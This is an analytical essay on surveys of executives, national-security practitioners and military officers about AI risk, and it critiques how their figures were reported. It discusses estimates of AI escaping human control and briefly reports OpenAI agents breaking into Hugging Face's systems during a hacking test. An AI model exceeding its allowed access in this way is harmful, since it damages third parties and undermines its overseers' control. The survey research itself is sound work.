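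A year later, the institute asked whether excitement about AI had led to overinvestment. In *Dizzying deal delirium*, Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025) report that 60% of the chief executives polled thought it had not, while 40% were concerned and believed a correction was imminent. These executives were worried about share prices, so the 40% is not comparable to the 42% from 2023. In September 2025, Yale surveyed 70 executives in Washington about White House policies such as tariffs, according to Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025).

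### The Global Risks Perception Survey

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, surveys a much larger group about global risks. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers 33 risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". Respondents ranked this risk as follows.

| Period | Rank of adverse outcomes of AI | How the survey produces the rank |
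|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8th | Share of respondents who name it as the top risk (4%) |
| Next two years | 30th | Average severity score |
| Next ten years | 5th | Average severity score |

The same risk ranks 8th for 2026 and 30th for the two years to 2028, probably mainly because the rankings use different methods. For 2026, each respondent names one risk. For the longer periods, respondents score each risk from 1 to 7, and the ranking uses simple averages of those scores (Carrier Management, 2026). A risk that alarms a small minority does better under the first method. If 4% of respondents give AI a severity of 7 and everyone else gives it 3, its average is 3.16, which puts it below a risk that everyone scores at 4 and nobody names as the worst.

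The climb from 30th to 5th is also a change in rank rather than severity. If many risks have similar scores, a small increase can move one of them past twenty others. AI rose the most in rank between the two periods, but the score for biodiversity loss, which the report ranks second over ten years, worsened the most.

Some journalists have mistaken the jump for a change over time. The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI’s downside pose top global risks for business* describes AI as moving from 30th place "as of last year" to fifth in the latest rankings, but both ranks come from the same survey. In the ten-year ranking, AI rose one place from the previous year's survey, from sixth to fifth.

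The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents may regard AI's dangers as distant, or as part of other risks. Misinformation ranks second over two years and fourth over ten, and respondents worried about AI-generated propaganda may have counted it as misinformation. The Forum also links AI's ten-year rank to anxiety about labour markets, societies and security. A high score for AI is therefore weak evidence of how many respondents had extinction or loss of control in mind.

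Another question, slightly closer to the subject of catastrophe, asked respondents to choose one of five words for the outlook in each area, from "calm" to "stormy". The report associates the middle option, "unsettled", with a moderate risk of global catastrophes. For technology, 32% chose "calm" or "stable" over two years and 18% over ten. The other 82% therefore chose a ten-year outlook that the World Economic Forum associates with at least a moderate risk of global catastrophes. Many of them probably chose "unsettled" without that risk in mind, and the question covered all technology, not just AI.

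The World Economic Forum says that its 1,300 or so respondents come from academia, government, international organisations and civil society as well as business, so these results don't represent business leaders either. Entrepreneur's *This Is the No. 1 Thing 1,300 Business Leaders Are Worried About* wrongly describes all of them as business leaders. The report gives private-sector results separately, and these are a better guide to executives' views.

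The World Economic Forum also runs an Executive Opinion Survey, which covers only business leaders. Wells (2025), in *Economic downturn fears top G20 business leaders' risk concerns*, reports more than 11,000 responses from 116 countries, or about 95 per country. An economic downturn was the leading concern in the G20 countries for the third year running. Risk & Insurance's *Business Leaders Elevate Social and Technology Risks Alongside Economic Concerns* (2025) reports that misinformation entered the top five for the first time. The Forum's partners in this survey are the insurance broker Marsh McLennan and the insurer Zurich, which sell protection against some of the risks that executives report.

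### Risk to the firm and risk to society

Large surveys by consultancies and business associations mostly measure risk to the firm. An insurer, for example, could lose money because it bought an AI system that doesn't work, because customers sue over a faulty decision, or because a rival adopted AI sooner. An executive who reports a high risk from AI may therefore mean that the company is using too little of it. Society loses little if one insurer overtakes another, but policyholders across the country could suffer if every insurer relied on the same faulty model, even if no insurer fell behind its rivals.

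| Survey | Respondents | What it asked about AI | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, June 2023 | 119 chief executives | Could it destroy humanity? | Everyone |
| Yale, June 2025 | Chief executives at a summit of more than 150 | Has excitement led to overinvestment? | Mainly investors |
| Global Risks Perception Survey | Over 1,300 leaders and experts | How severe are its adverse outcomes? | The world |
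| PwC | 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories | Has it cut costs and raised revenue? | The firm |
| Conference Board | Over 1,700 executives | What is your top priority for AI? | The firm |
| Boston Consulting Group | 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives | Will you keep investing if it doesn't pay off? | The firm |

PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, interviewed chief executives between 30 September and 10 November 2025. BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026) reports that only 12% said AI had both lowered costs and raised revenue, and contrasts this with the previous year, when 56% said AI had made their companies more efficient. The two figures don't show that AI has become less useful, because a company that cut costs without raising revenue would count towards the 56% but not the 12%.

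The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 33% of chief executives worldwide and 46% of those in the US said their top priority for AI was measuring its return on investment, according to Athens CEO's *Survey* (2026). The question was about priorities within the company, so the result does not show whether these executives also fear that AI will harm society.

Consultancies that sell advice on AI can use almost any result to promote their services. Bain's *The 2026 CEO Agenda* reports that more than 80% of chief executives are not satisfied with what AI delivers, and says that companies often deploy it too narrowly. A company that agrees might hire a consultancy to help it deploy AI more widely. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) relays a claim by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that companies whose leaders are deeply engaged with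 AI are 12 times more likely to be among the 5% that benefit most from it. This implies that chief executives should get involved, but leaders may also spend more time on AI because it is already making money.

Commercial interest probably affects a consultancy's choice of questions more than the percentages it reports. A consultancy has an obvious reason to ask what stops clients from adopting AI, and much less reason to ask whether society would be safer if companies adopted it more slowly.

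### Why executives keep investing

Many commentators found it strange that chief executives could fear AI and keep buying it. Gizmodo pointed out that the people who expected AI to end humanity were also the ones "hiring" it. The simplest explanation is that the executives were inconsistent. Answering a poll at a summit has no consequences for them, and an executive may agree that AI could destroy humanity without acting on that view.

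An alternative explanation is that competition leaves no single firm a reason to stop. Let L be the loss that a firm's leaders attach to a catastrophe, and let d be the amount by which the probability of catastrophe falls if their firm alone slows down. Slowing alone also costs the firm c, because rivals get ahead. The firm will carry on if

d × L < c

If all firms slow down together, the probability falls by a larger amount, D. The cost to each firm, k, is probably smaller than c, because nobody falls behind. Every firm then prefers a joint slowdown if

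D × L > k

Both conditions can hold at once. Suppose L is 100, c is 5 and k is 3, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if every firm continues, 9.8% if one slows and 4% if all slow. Slowing alone would reduce a firm's expected loss by 0.2 at a cost of 5, so the firm continues. A joint slowdown would reduce that loss by 6 at a cost of 3, so the firm would welcome one. Its leaders could sincerely warn of disaster and keep investing without contradicting themselves.

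Business surveys offer some evidence of competitive pressure. In BCG's survey, 94% of chief executives said they would maintain or increase their AI investment in 2026 even if it did not pay off, according to Futurism, and Western executives were more likely than others to mention pressure or a fear of falling behind. The World Economic Forum's article on the survey reports that about half of the chief executives tied their own jobs to success with AI, which gives them a personal motive to spend that could persist even if rival firms slowed down. However, BCG asked about investments that might lose money, and executives who would risk company money to keep up with rivals would not necessarily risk human survival for the same reason.

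The argument from competition applies best to companies that develop the most powerful systems. Walmart and Coca-Cola mainly use AI that other firms built. If Walmart stopped using it to forecast demand for groceries, the risk of extinction would hardly change, so d is close to zero whatever its competitors do. Most of the executives in the Yale poll could therefore fear advanced AI and still have little reason to stop using ordinary business software. Their spending helps finance the developers, but each customer's contribution is small.

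The heads of AI companies face the conflict more directly. Sonnenfeld and Henriques cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". In September 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reported that Altman and Amodei, whose companies continue to develop AI, had urged world leaders to cooperate on governing it, warning that it could outpace humanity's ability to control it.

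Amodei had also called on AI companies to slow development, as the competition reading predicts of a leader who won't stop alone. But rivals may find it hard to reach an agreement even if they all want one. *Politico*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant about an American poll, notes that a simultaneous slowdown by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could look like collusion and violate US antitrust law.

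Competition is also a convenient excuse, because it lets an executive express concern and blame rivals for the lack of action. Some executives may believe the benefits are worth the risk, which would make their behaviour consistent with their concern. Someone who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe and a good chance of curing major diseases might continue even without competitors. In the Yale poll, 87% thought the opportunity was not overstated, which suggests that this view could be common.

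### Questions that would separate the explanations

No known survey has asked executives both whether they would slow down alone and whether they would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone. Their answers would distinguish most of these explanations if the survey also asked how likely they thought a defined catastrophe was by a fixed date. The table shows the expected answers from executives who report a substantial risk.

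| Explanation | Would slow down alone | Would accept a binding slowdown for all firms | Further answer to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | No | Yes | Slowing alone would mainly help rivals |
| The benefits justify the risk | No | No | The expected gains are worth the danger |
| Inconsistency | No | No | The expected gains are not worth the danger |
| The firm only uses AI | No | Yes, for developers | Our own use makes no difference to the risk |

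Pollsters would need to survey AI developers and ordinary business users separately. For a developer, "slowing down" means training less powerful models, but for a retailer it could mean buying fewer chatbots. There are too few leading developers for a percentage to be useful, so interviews with their chief executives and directors would be better than a poll.

A randomised question could measure more directly how competition affects the answers of business users of AI. The pollster would ask half the respondents whether they would delay a risky AI project for a year, and the other half whether they would do so if their main competitors had to delay too. If the second group is much more willing, competition is influencing the answers. With 119 respondents split into two groups, the difference would have to be about 18 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable from chance. Because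 the questions are assigned at random, the comparison would be valid even at an invitation-only summit, but it would apply only to the guests who answered.

Anonymity would also help executives answer candidly. Axios reports that business leaders criticised White House policies in Yale's private survey but stayed relatively quiet in public for fear of retribution. Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* describes the Yale polls as informal and anonymous. Executives whose companies' share prices depend on enthusiasm for AI may be just as reluctant to express doubts about it under their own names.

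But executives risk as little by anonymously supporting a joint slowdown as by anonymously expressing alarm, especially if they don't expect a slowdown to happen. A more demanding question would describe a specific law, its start date and its cost to the respondent's firm. Researchers could then compare each industry's answers with what its companies and trade associations tell legislators. If most executives in an industry say they would welcome binding limits on AI while their lobbyists oppose every bill that contains them, competition is a poor explanation for their behaviour.

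## National-security practitioners in the United States

In the spring and summer of 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked American national-security practitioners how likely a defined AI catastrophe was by specific dates. No other known survey of an American elite group covers catastrophic AI risk in as much detail. The Yale poll, for example, asked chief executives whether AI could destroy humanity, but not how likely they thought it was. The IST survey's main weakness is that nearly all of its 111 respondents had already worked on AI policy.

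When IST (2025) launched the project, it said it wanted to learn when officials expect advanced AI, what harm they fear from it and how much risk they would accept for its benefits. It modeled the project on the decision faced by Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead.

The Future of Life Institute, the funder and partner, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. None of the red lines in the published results would impose such a ban, so the researchers apparently did not ask respondents about the funder's main demand. Two IST staff wrote the report with two colleagues from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters about future events.

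### Recruitment and data cleaning

The researchers invited people from their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). They sent 350 invitations, and 111 people (32%) completed the survey. Each could claim $150 for answering more than 70 questions, which took 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen answered in an interview, and the researchers acknowledge that those people may have given more socially acceptable answers.

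About 97 respondents (87%) had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. The report combines current and former officials, so readers cannot tell how many still serve.

The percentages for each department apply only to those 97 people. DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* that nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department, but 47% of 97 is about 46 people, or 41% of the full sample of 111. The 17% who had worked in or for Congress are about 16 people, whereas 17% of the full sample would be about 19.

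The researchers checked the answers for errors and made few changes. To forecast when advanced AI will arrive, each respondent gave three years, by which they thought the chance of arrival would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The years should run from earliest to latest, but 19 respondents put them in the wrong order. Two had exactly reversed them, and the researchers corrected those. For the other 17, the researchers kept the middle year and discarded the other two.

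About one in six respondents therefore had trouble expressing uncertainty in this format. The questions that asked for a single probability had no comparable check, so the researchers could confirm that an answer lay between 0 and 100 but not that the respondent had thought it through.

All respondents also saw the answer options in the same order. People sometimes favour options near the top of a list, which could have affected the rankings of threats. A repeat of the survey could easily avoid this problem by shuffling the options for each respondent.

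### When they expect advanced AI

The researchers asked about "AGI-like" systems, which have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems, which significantly surpass humans in all domains. The median best guess for the arrival of AGI-like systems was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected them by 2035. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds that the median respondent was 90% confident of seeing them by 2040.

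The median estimate for the transition to ASI-like systems was 2038. Twenty respondents said it would never happen. It is unclear from the report whether the median includes them. If it doesn't, including them would move it later.

Respondents disagreed about whether anyone would see AGI coming. Asked if reliable warning signs would precede it, 39% were confident and 39% were sceptical.

### Losing control and catastrophe

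Respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. The estimates clustered towards the two ends of the range, so few were close to the median.

In its press release, IST wrote that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", which misstates a median probability as a share of people. The published figures don't show exactly how many respondents thought the scenario more likely than not, but the share lies between a quarter and a half, because at least half gave 33% or less and at least a quarter gave 75% or more. According to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said at the launch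 event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which a median of 33% does not support.

Another problem is that the report and its press release describe the event differently. The report describes AI operating "outside human control", and the press release adds "with no way to regain it". A runaway program that engineers shut down after two days could count under the report's wording but not under the press release's, which is closer to what most researchers mean by loss of control. The 33% is therefore hard to interpret without checking the questionnaire.

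The answers on catastrophe suggest that many respondents had the milder event in mind. The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. 40% of respondents put the probability at 5% or more, including 26% who put it at 10% or more. Most of the others chose 1% to just under 5%. A majority put the probability of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

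A respondent who gave a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years and a 4% chance of catastrophe by 2050 would expect at most about one in eight losses of control to kill 10 million people. That upper limit assumes that every catastrophe would begin with a loss of control in those ten years. The catastrophe figure also covers deliberate misuse and a longer period, so the implied share is probably lower.

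The threshold of 10 million deaths also makes the result hard to compare with other surveys. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 272 AI experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if current trends continued. The study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. A severe cyberattack on banks could meet that definition without killing anyone. The experts may therefore be no more pessimistic than the security practitioners, although their figures look much worse.

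### How much risk they would accept

The researchers also asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1% and 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

The researchers compared these limits with the same people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2050. In the survey's most prominent result, 61% put the risk at or above the level they consider acceptable. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. The headcounts below are calculated from the published percentages.

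| Estimated risk compared with the respondent's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No comparison possible | 55 | – | 50% |

The 61% combines the first two rows. Nine of those 34 people chose the same range for both answers, but their two numbers may have differed. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and would accept 0.9% would choose the range below 1% both times and be counted as "at or above", even though they would accept the risk. Only 45% clearly put the risk above their limit. The report still says in one place that "most" respondents believe the risk already exceeds their own threshold, and a chart heading in the appendix makes the same claim.

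The press release omits the smaller base and presents the 61% as if it applied to all 111 respondents. The method of Dominitz and Manski, which assumes nothing about missing answers, gives a range of 31% to 80% for the share of all respondents who put the risk at or above their limit. That share would be a majority if at least 22 of the 55 respondents with missing answers (40%) also put the risk that high, which is plausible, though nobody has checked.

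If all 111 answered the question about limits, about 27 of the people missing from the comparison were too uncertain to name one. The other 28 or so named a limit but gave no concrete estimate of the risk. People who named no limit may think that no such risk is acceptable, or that a single number is the wrong way to decide. Those who gave no estimate may be more careful than their colleagues. Some may have no view that the comparison could capture.

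The two questions also differ in scope, since one covers all AI catastrophes, including those caused by terrorists or hostile states, and the other asks how much risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Suppose a respondent puts the total risk at 8%, believes 7 points of it would remain even if the United States slowed down, and would accept up to 3% to lead. The comparison would count this person as seeing an unacceptable risk, even though they attribute only 1 point to the pursuit of leadership. A follow-up question could ask how far the risk would fall if the United States slowed down.

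### Threats and priorities

Asked to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%, followed by cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI, both with 39%. Adversarial misuse probably ranked first partly because the option covers several very different dangers.

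The most common concern about AI in the armed forces was that it would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can control (62% of respondents put this in their top three). A majority (54%) expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the US and China, while 7% expected it to reduce that risk. Most respondents (61%) supported arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10% opposed them, and most of the rest were uncertain or gave qualified support.

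The survey is weaker evidence that practitioners want to slow down. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, write that respondents' preferred balance between speed and safety is "already tilted toward caution". On that question, 38% chose a balanced approach, while 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed, a gap of about three people.

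More than a third of the 111 respondents rated the lack of international norms for military AI as extremely concerning, the top score on a five-point scale, but none gave that score to any other diplomatic risk. That would be surprising in a group this size, so the result looks like a mistake. The form may have offered different options for the other risks, or someone may have coded the answers wrongly.

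### Red lines

Respondents also chose which limits on AI they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| AI must not autonomously start military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
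| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The near-unanimity on nuclear weapons is reassuring, but the position is easy for respondents to take because US policy already keeps AI out of launch decisions. In July 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI in those decisions but left out a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

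Practitioners gave the least support to limits on autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance, and were split on both. These limits were in dispute at the time, and contract talks between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over them in early 2026. Ordinary Americans were also split on autonomous weapons, with 48% opposed to developing them in a Gallup survey.

Respondents seem to have picked red lines from a list, so the 44% who did not choose the one on lethal autonomy may oppose that limit, be unsure about it or consider it a lower priority. Respondents also gave "fully autonomous lethal systems" the second-highest score among the risks of military AI. Some may regard such weapons as dangerous but want to allow exceptions, such as a defence system that must shoot down a missile before anyone can approve the shot. Asking whether respondents supported, opposed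 or were unsure about each limit would have separated these views.

### Results from 42 people and 25 people

After the general questions, respondents could answer optional sections on cybersecurity (42 did), nuclear weapons (42) and chemical and biological weapons (25). Others often omit these smaller sample sizes when they report the results.

In the cybersecurity section, 85% wanted oversight before AI systems reach advanced cyber capabilities, and 93% favoured some kind of regulatory standard. A Russian news article, *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026), presents both as shares of all 111 respondents. The 93% is actually 39 of the 42 people who answered, or 35% of the full sample. Cybersecurity Dive mentions the 111 respondents, then quotes percentages from this section without saying how many people answered it. The main report does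 the same when it discusses whether operators could regain control of an AI agent that exceeds its limits.

The 93% is also weaker than it sounds, because it combines three answers to a question about which approach to regulating AI's cyber risks would be most effective. A mixture of federal and sector rules was chosen by 36%, sector-specific standards by 31%, and mandatory federal requirements across sectors by 26%. The press release reported the total as 93% "in favor of mandatory regulations", although only the last option, which about 11 people chose, has "mandatory" in its published description.

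The report describes the 42 as "mostly cybersecurity experts". If the 16% who named cybersecurity as an area of expertise are a share of all respondents, they number about 18, fewer than half of 42.

Half of the 42 people in the nuclear section thought the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command and control outweighed the benefits, and 21% viewed it positively. They most feared that AI would give faulty recommendations and that commanders under time pressure would trust its recommendations too readily.

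Of the 25 who answered on chemical and biological weapons, 33% (about eight people) said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone develops a bioweapon, and 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who contributed to the report, misquoted the first figure as 70% at the launch and found the agreement striking.

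### Whom the respondents represent

More than 93% of the respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. The most common field of expertise was technology or technology policy, at 55%, compared with 35% for defence. The survey included hardly any national-security practitioners from outside AI, such as an infantry colonel or a diplomat who had never dealt with it.

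IST's network probably contributed to this. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published seven months before the survey report, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) wrote about the warning signs that should alert governments to a loss of control. Two of the three then worked on the survey. People who know an organisation through such work are likely to take the danger seriously. The researchers acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue and share the institute's interest in risk.

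Shanahan and Reiner are less careful in the foreword. They write that the results come from "conversations with over 100 experts", a number meant to ensure that the group "was not overly biased in either direction". Only 16 of the 111 were interviewed. A larger sample reduces random error, but not bias in how researchers choose people.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of all national-security practitioners work on AI policy, and that 90% of them see at least a 10% chance that AI will operate outside human control, compared with 50% of their colleagues. The true share for the whole group would be 54%. A sample in which 93% work on AI policy would give about 87%, which happens to match the figure IST reported. Recruiting 1,110 people through the same networks would still have given about 87%, and the larger sample would have made the estimate look more reliable without making it more accurate.

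Weighting could not have made the result reliable, because only seven or eight respondents had never worked on AI policy. Weighting them to 90% of the sample would make the survey no more precise than a random sample of ten people.

There are still good reasons to survey informed people. Someone who had never thought about AI could only have guessed the answers to many of the questions. Reiner said at the launch that the respondents work with AI every day and have to make decisions about it. The report describes them as the people who write threat assessments and sit on interagency groups, and who would be the first to receive a warning about AI and act on it. It also draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that many conflicts arise because leaders misread each other and their situation. If he is right, officials' beliefs about AI can affect whether a crisis escalates,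 even when those beliefs are wrong.

National-security practitioners are also hard to reach. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the report, said her organisation had struggled to survey them before. The Institute for Security and Technology calls its survey the first unclassified one of national-security practitioners. Lushenko had already surveyed officers about their trust in military AI, so the claim holds only for surveys this broad.

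The results can therefore be used to describe officials and experts who specialise in AI, but they don't support the foreword's claim that they are a "verdict" the national-security community has already reached. In their written answers, respondents said that the security establishment underestimates how fast AI is improving, and that colleagues were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years before. The question invited criticism by asking for the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, but if the criticism is fair, most of the community does not yet think as these respondents do.

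To check whether other practitioners give similar answers, IST could send a few of its questions to a random sample from a staff directory or a war college's alumni list, with an invitation that does not mention AI. Even 100 replies would be enough to tell.

### Before the Hugging Face breach

The survey closed on 15 July 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so respondents could not have taken it into account unless they had inside knowledge. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that the recent incidents "all happened after the survey closed", but this attack happened before it closed.

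She expects that such incidents would have changed the answers, and suggests using the survey as a baseline. A second round could show whether estimates of AI operating outside human control have risen, provided the researchers survey the same people. If they recruited through their networks again, the breach might attract more worried respondents, and readers could not tell a change of opinion from a change in who answered.

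IST could run a smaller test with its existing data. Anthropic released its Mythos 5 model on 9 June, about halfway through the survey period, amid wide debate about what such systems could do. IST knows when each person responded, so it could compare answers from before and after that date. However, early respondents may differ from late ones, and with 111 respondents only a large shift would stand out. Several respondents wrote that their forecasts had shortened in recent months, so opinions may already have been changing before anyone heard about Hugging Face.

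## Military officers and foreign-policy scholars on military AI

The practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology said which limits they would put on military AI, while researchers who study serving officers have mostly asked when officers would trust it. The best-known work is by Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar who ran two experiments at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Both experiments are now partly dated because the officers were imagining future systems, and by 2026 US Central Command was reportedly using an AI targeting tool, the Maven Smart System, extensively in the war against Iran.

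### How the conjoint experiment worked

An officer's trust in an AI system could depend on many factors, such as its accuracy, its purpose and who controls it. Officers asked about each factor separately may call them all important. In a conjoint experiment, respondents instead rate whole profiles whose features vary at random, and the researcher uses the ratings to estimate how much each feature mattered.

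Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. Each profile described nine features:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- precision
- autonomy (manual, shared between human and machine, or full)
- the number of civilian casualties
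- the number of friendly troops saved
- the contribution to the mission
- regulation (none, domestic or international)
- another country that had adopted the technology, such as China or France

Each officer rated nine profiles from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, producing more than 800 ratings. The features can combine in thousands of ways, so most combinations never appeared. Researchers can still estimate the effect of a single feature, because the other features vary at random and tend to balance out.

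The usual measure is the average marginal component effect. For a feature with levels a and b, it is:

effect of a = average rating of profiles with a − average rating of profiles with b

Here is a small example with invented ratings. Two officers each rate four systems.

| Purpose | Shared control | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | 5 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Strikes | 4 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

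Systems with shared control average 4 and fully autonomous ones average 3, so full autonomy lowers the average rating by 1 point. Lushenko converted his ratings from a scale spanning four points to one from 0 to 1, which would make the effect −0.25.

An average effect depends on the mix of profiles as well as on the people who rate them. In the example, full autonomy lowers ratings by half a point for intelligence collection and by 1.5 points for strikes. If three-quarters of the systems had been for intelligence collection, the average effect would have been −0.75 instead of −1, with no change in either officer's opinions.

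### What raised and lowered trust

The table shows Lushenko's main estimates, with the last column converted back to the original scale.

| Change in the profile | Effect, 0–1 scale | Effect, 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Highest number of civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.24 |
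| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.36 |

Neither the platform nor the other country that used the technology had a clear effect. Officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manual operation, so their trust did not simply rise with the degree of human control. The combination of full autonomy and strikes lowered trust by 0.12.

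The size of an effect depends on how far apart the researcher sets the levels, so the results don't show that civilian casualties matter almost three times as much to officers as precision does. According to one officer's comment, the highest level was 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties, an enormous step from 0–2. The step from "moderate" to "maximum" precision may be small by comparison.

Lushenko's figures show that officers wanted some oversight, but not that they preferred the international regulation he emphasises. Average trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He also reports that congressional approval raises trust by 0.14, but that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. It compares officers who favour a role for Congress with those who don't, and because congressional approval was not varied at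 random, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The officers gave higher ratings than Lushenko suggests when he describes them as sceptical. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, as did systems with only moderate precision. Of the averages he gives in the text, only the one for the highest civilian casualties (0.47) is below neutral. Most officers seem to have been willing to trust an AI system moderately unless it killed a great many civilians.

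The profiles also included outcomes, such as civilian deaths, that no commander knows in advance. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. An officer who has just read that a system killed 200 civilians is no longer predicting how it will perform, so the low rating may be a judgment of the result.

The scenario also doesn't match the article's title. The officers read about an Army technology in a war that had already begun, but the article presents their ratings as trust in AI for "strategic-level decision-making", such as debates about whether to use force, and as evidence about crisis escalation. Lushenko's earlier account of the same survey described it as a study of working with machines on the battlefield, which fits the wording better. He argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, but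 also suggests that sceptics add scenarios specifically about deterrence or ending a war. Until someone does, the results provide little evidence of how officers would treat an AI system that recommended escalation.

### Approving what they do not trust

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes another experiment by Lushenko, with five groups of officers. Four groups each read about one use of AI, either tactical or strategic, with either human or machine oversight. The fifth group read a baseline version without those details. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

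Officers objected most to strategic decisions under machine oversight. Compared with the baseline group, trust was 18.8% lower and support 18.3% lower. When humans oversaw AI that helped with strategy, trust was 10.5% lower. For tactical AI under machine oversight, where machines would in effect direct soldiers in combat, officers' support was significantly higher than their trust. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare that goes against their preferences.

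The gap between average support and average trust doesn't show how many officers approve of something they distrust. Suppose 20 officers all rate their support at 4 and their trust at 3. Average support is a point higher, but nobody distrusts the system. Now suppose all 20 rate their support at 4, while ten rate their trust at 5 and ten at 1. The averages are the same, but half the officers approve of a system they strongly distrust. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the share of officers who rated support high and trust low.

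An officer could reasonably support adopting a system without trusting it. They may want the Army to buy the system, test it and train with it before anyone relies on it. They may also think that refusing it would leave the advantage to an enemy, whether or not they expect it to work well. In this experiment, officers who believed that other countries' adoption compels the United States to follow tended to trust the technology more, but in the conjoint experiment, learning that China or Russia had the system made no clear difference to trust.

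The experiment cannot show how officers would act in command. A commander who distrusts the system might ignore its advice, check each recommendation carefully, or follow the advice because a superior insisted. Only ignoring the advice would waste the technology, and most safety rules call for careful checking.

### What people do with AI advice

Newer experiments measure reliance directly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each round randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested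 or still being tested.

The researchers looked for two errors. Automation bias means relying too much on a machine, and here it meant switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Algorithm aversion means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

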